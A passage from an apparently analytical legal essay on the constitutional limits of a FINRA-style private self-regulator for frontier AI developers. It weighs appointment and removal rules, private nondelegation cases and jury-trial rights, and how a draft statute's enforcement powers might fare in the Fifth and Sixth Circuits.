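On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body and "is subordinate to the SEC". Alpine also claimed a right to a jury trial, but Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell had no jurisdiction over that claim, which must go directly to an appeals court. Alpine had not appealed by the next day, according to AltsWire.

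Howell's decision helps supporters of a FINRA for AI, but it does not bind other courts. FINRA also has a practical advantage in court, because striking it down would disrupt a system that about 3,200 firms already depend on. A new AI body would lack that protection, since blocking it would mostly preserve the status quo.

### Who appoints and removes the people in charge

Developers could also argue that the government has to appoint the body's leaders. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president must appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser officers. An officer is, roughly, someone who holds a continuing government position and has significant legal authority.

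In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB's board members as officers. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause too. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control, so it let the SEC dismiss board members at will. Recent SEC chairmen have used that power to replace the board.

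*Trump v. Slaughter* removed the other layer of protection against dismissal. In March 2025, Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Thomas explains that, after the Supreme Court's ruling, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will.

For Thomas, this is a reason to prefer a private board, whose directors the president still cannot fire.

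Critics object to a private board for the same reason. Morgan (2026), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law but no public official appoints its leaders. Morgan argues that an AI version would have the same defect because "the presidency can't be privatized". Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a Cato Institute post, similarly argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

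This objection is serious in principle, because voters can hold a president responsible for a bad regulator only if the president can do something about it. Courts have so far rejected it. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law for public purposes and permanently controls the appointment of most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit found that the racing Authority did not meet this test, even though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Howell also treated FINRA as private. Lower courts have to follow the test unless the Supreme Court changes it.

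In a partial dissent in Alpine's case, Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit criticized FINRA for claiming to be too private for the Appointments Clause to apply but too much like the government for the nondelegation doctrine to apply. According to Ryan, another judge reconciled these positions in *Kim v. FINRA* (2023) by reasoning that the two rules require different amounts of control. An agency can supervise a private body closely enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine without controlling it so completely that it becomes part of the government.

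That answer is logical, but it limits how an AI body can be set up. The supervisor must control the body's decisions without appointing most of its board. Thomas's plan to let the supervisor veto new directors should be acceptable. His suggestion that the statute might name the first independent directors is riskier, because challengers could argue that Congress had itself appointed federal officers, which it may not do. Thomas's alternative, a selection committee, would avoid that problem.

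Morgan's objection is also fairly narrow, because Congress could largely meet it by having government officials appoint the AI body's board, as the SEC appoints the PCAOB's. In court, the PCAOB has argued that the private nondelegation doctrine does not apply to it because it counts as part of the government. But if officials appointed the AI body's board, the president could replace its members through the supervisor, which is what Thomas wants to prevent. Under current law, it is hard to give a board both protection from the president and broad power to punish.

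### Which powers an AI body could have

The table compares five powers that people have proposed for an AI body, assuming that companies have to obey it.

| Power | Legal risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tests | Low | Supervisor approves binding tests and can change them |
| Certifying models | Fairly low | Supervisor makes the final decision |
| Demanding records | High in the Fifth Circuit | Supervisor approves each demand |
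| Fining developers | High | Supervisor confirms small fines and sues for large ones |
| Blocking a release | High | Supervisor decides within days |

If developers are free to ignore a private regulator's tests, the regulator has no government power over those developers. Even a binding test should be constitutional if the government supervisor approves it and can change it, since all three appeals courts that have considered this arrangement for horse racing have accepted it.

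**Certificates.** In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit upheld a rule that let federal health officials approve certain Medicaid payments only if an actuary certified them under a private board's standards. The court upheld the rule because officials had the final say. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers should be fairly safe from a similar challenge, since they report to the government and cannot punish anyone. But when the Supreme Court declined to review *Rettig* in 2022, three justices suggested that they would like to strengthen the private nondelegation doctrine.

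**Records.** FINRA can demand documents without asking the SEC, and it usually bars people who refuse to respond. Under Duncan's reasoning, an AI body could not do this on its own. A developer can agree to open its files, as Anthropic did for METR, but that agreement protects the body less against a constitutional challenge if the company has to agree to stay in business. People in horse racing also had to accept the Authority's searches and subpoenas, and the Fifth Circuit still held its enforcement powers unconstitutional.

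**Fines** also raise the question of jury trials. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go to court, where the defendant can have a jury, to fine someone for securities fraud. Ryan, who represents companies and individuals challenging the PCAOB, argues that private regulators should have to do the same, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. An AI body could argue that a case about a skipped safety test is less like a traditional lawsuit than a fraud case is. But the Court in *Jarkesy* cared most about whether the payment was meant to punish, and a fine for skipping a test clearly would be. It would be safer for the supervisor to seek large fines in court. That would take longer, but delaying a fine does less harm than delaying a decision about a dangerous model.

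Alpine's case is the closest precedent for letting a private body block a model's release. Blocking one model would usually hurt a developer less than expulsion would have hurt Alpine, because the developer could keep selling its older models. A court might therefore let a private body hold a model for a few days. A hold of several months would be much harder to defend, because the model could be obsolete before the supervisor reviewed the decision.

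### Does legal supervision make the body too slow?

The Cato Institute argues that loose government supervision of an AI body would let private people exercise public power without enough accountability, while close supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It suggests that Congress set deadlines for the supervising agency's reviews, send appeals to a designated court, and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while its appeal is pending.

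The dilemma is real for FINRA, which works on thousands of examinations and investigations a year, and for the racing Authority, which had published 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. If officials had to approve every step in cases like these, they would need a second bureaucracy. An AI body would have far fewer companies to oversee. If it sent each of 12 developers ten formal demands for records a year, the supervisor would have to approve 120, or about one every two working days, which a small team of lawyers and engineers could do.

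Disputes over whether to block a model would take the supervisor more work, because it would have to understand the technical evidence. A deadline helps only if Congress also decides what happens when the supervisor misses it. If the block then expires, an understaffed supervisor will let dangerous models through. If the block continues, a private body's decision could keep a product off the market indefinitely, and the developer could make much the same argument as Alpine.

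Congress could avoid this problem by prohibiting the release of a covered model until the supervisor approves it. The private body would test the model and make a recommendation, but the supervisor would decide. A slow supervisor could still delay a safe model, but the developer's complaint would be about a public agency, and courts have long experience with agency delay.

Cato's idea of temporary safeguards during an appeal could work for models on a developer's own servers, but not for open-weight models.

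### How well Thomas's draft would hold up

Thomas's draft handles rulemaking well. The supervisor would have to approve every new rule and could rewrite one, but only on subjects within the SRO's authority. That limit should be lawful as long as the supervisor can change a rule simply because it disagrees with the policy. The racing law's original defect was that the FTC lacked this power.

Letting the SRO update its benchmarks immediately is riskier, because changing a benchmark that a model must pass before release is much like changing a rule. The supervisor could approve some kinds of changes in advance, such as replacing leaked test questions, and review any change that raises or lowers the passing standard. The SRO could then make routine updates quickly without deciding on its own who may sell a model.

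The draft is weaker on enforcement. The Sixth Circuit would probably be satisfied with a right to appeal to the supervisor and the supervisor's own power to enforce the rules. The Fifth Circuit probably would not, because the SRO could still investigate and punish a developer without the supervisor's approval. Thomas published the draft seven weeks after Duncan's ruling, so a revised version should address that ruling. It should let the supervisor stop any investigation and require the supervisor's approval for compulsory demands, charges, penalties and settlements.

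Thomas's shared enforcement would still be useful if the SRO lost in court. The Fifth Circuit left the racing Authority's rules in place but struck down its power to enforce them. If a court did the same to an AI body, the supervisor could take over that body's cases, provided Congress had given the supervisor the staff to handle them.
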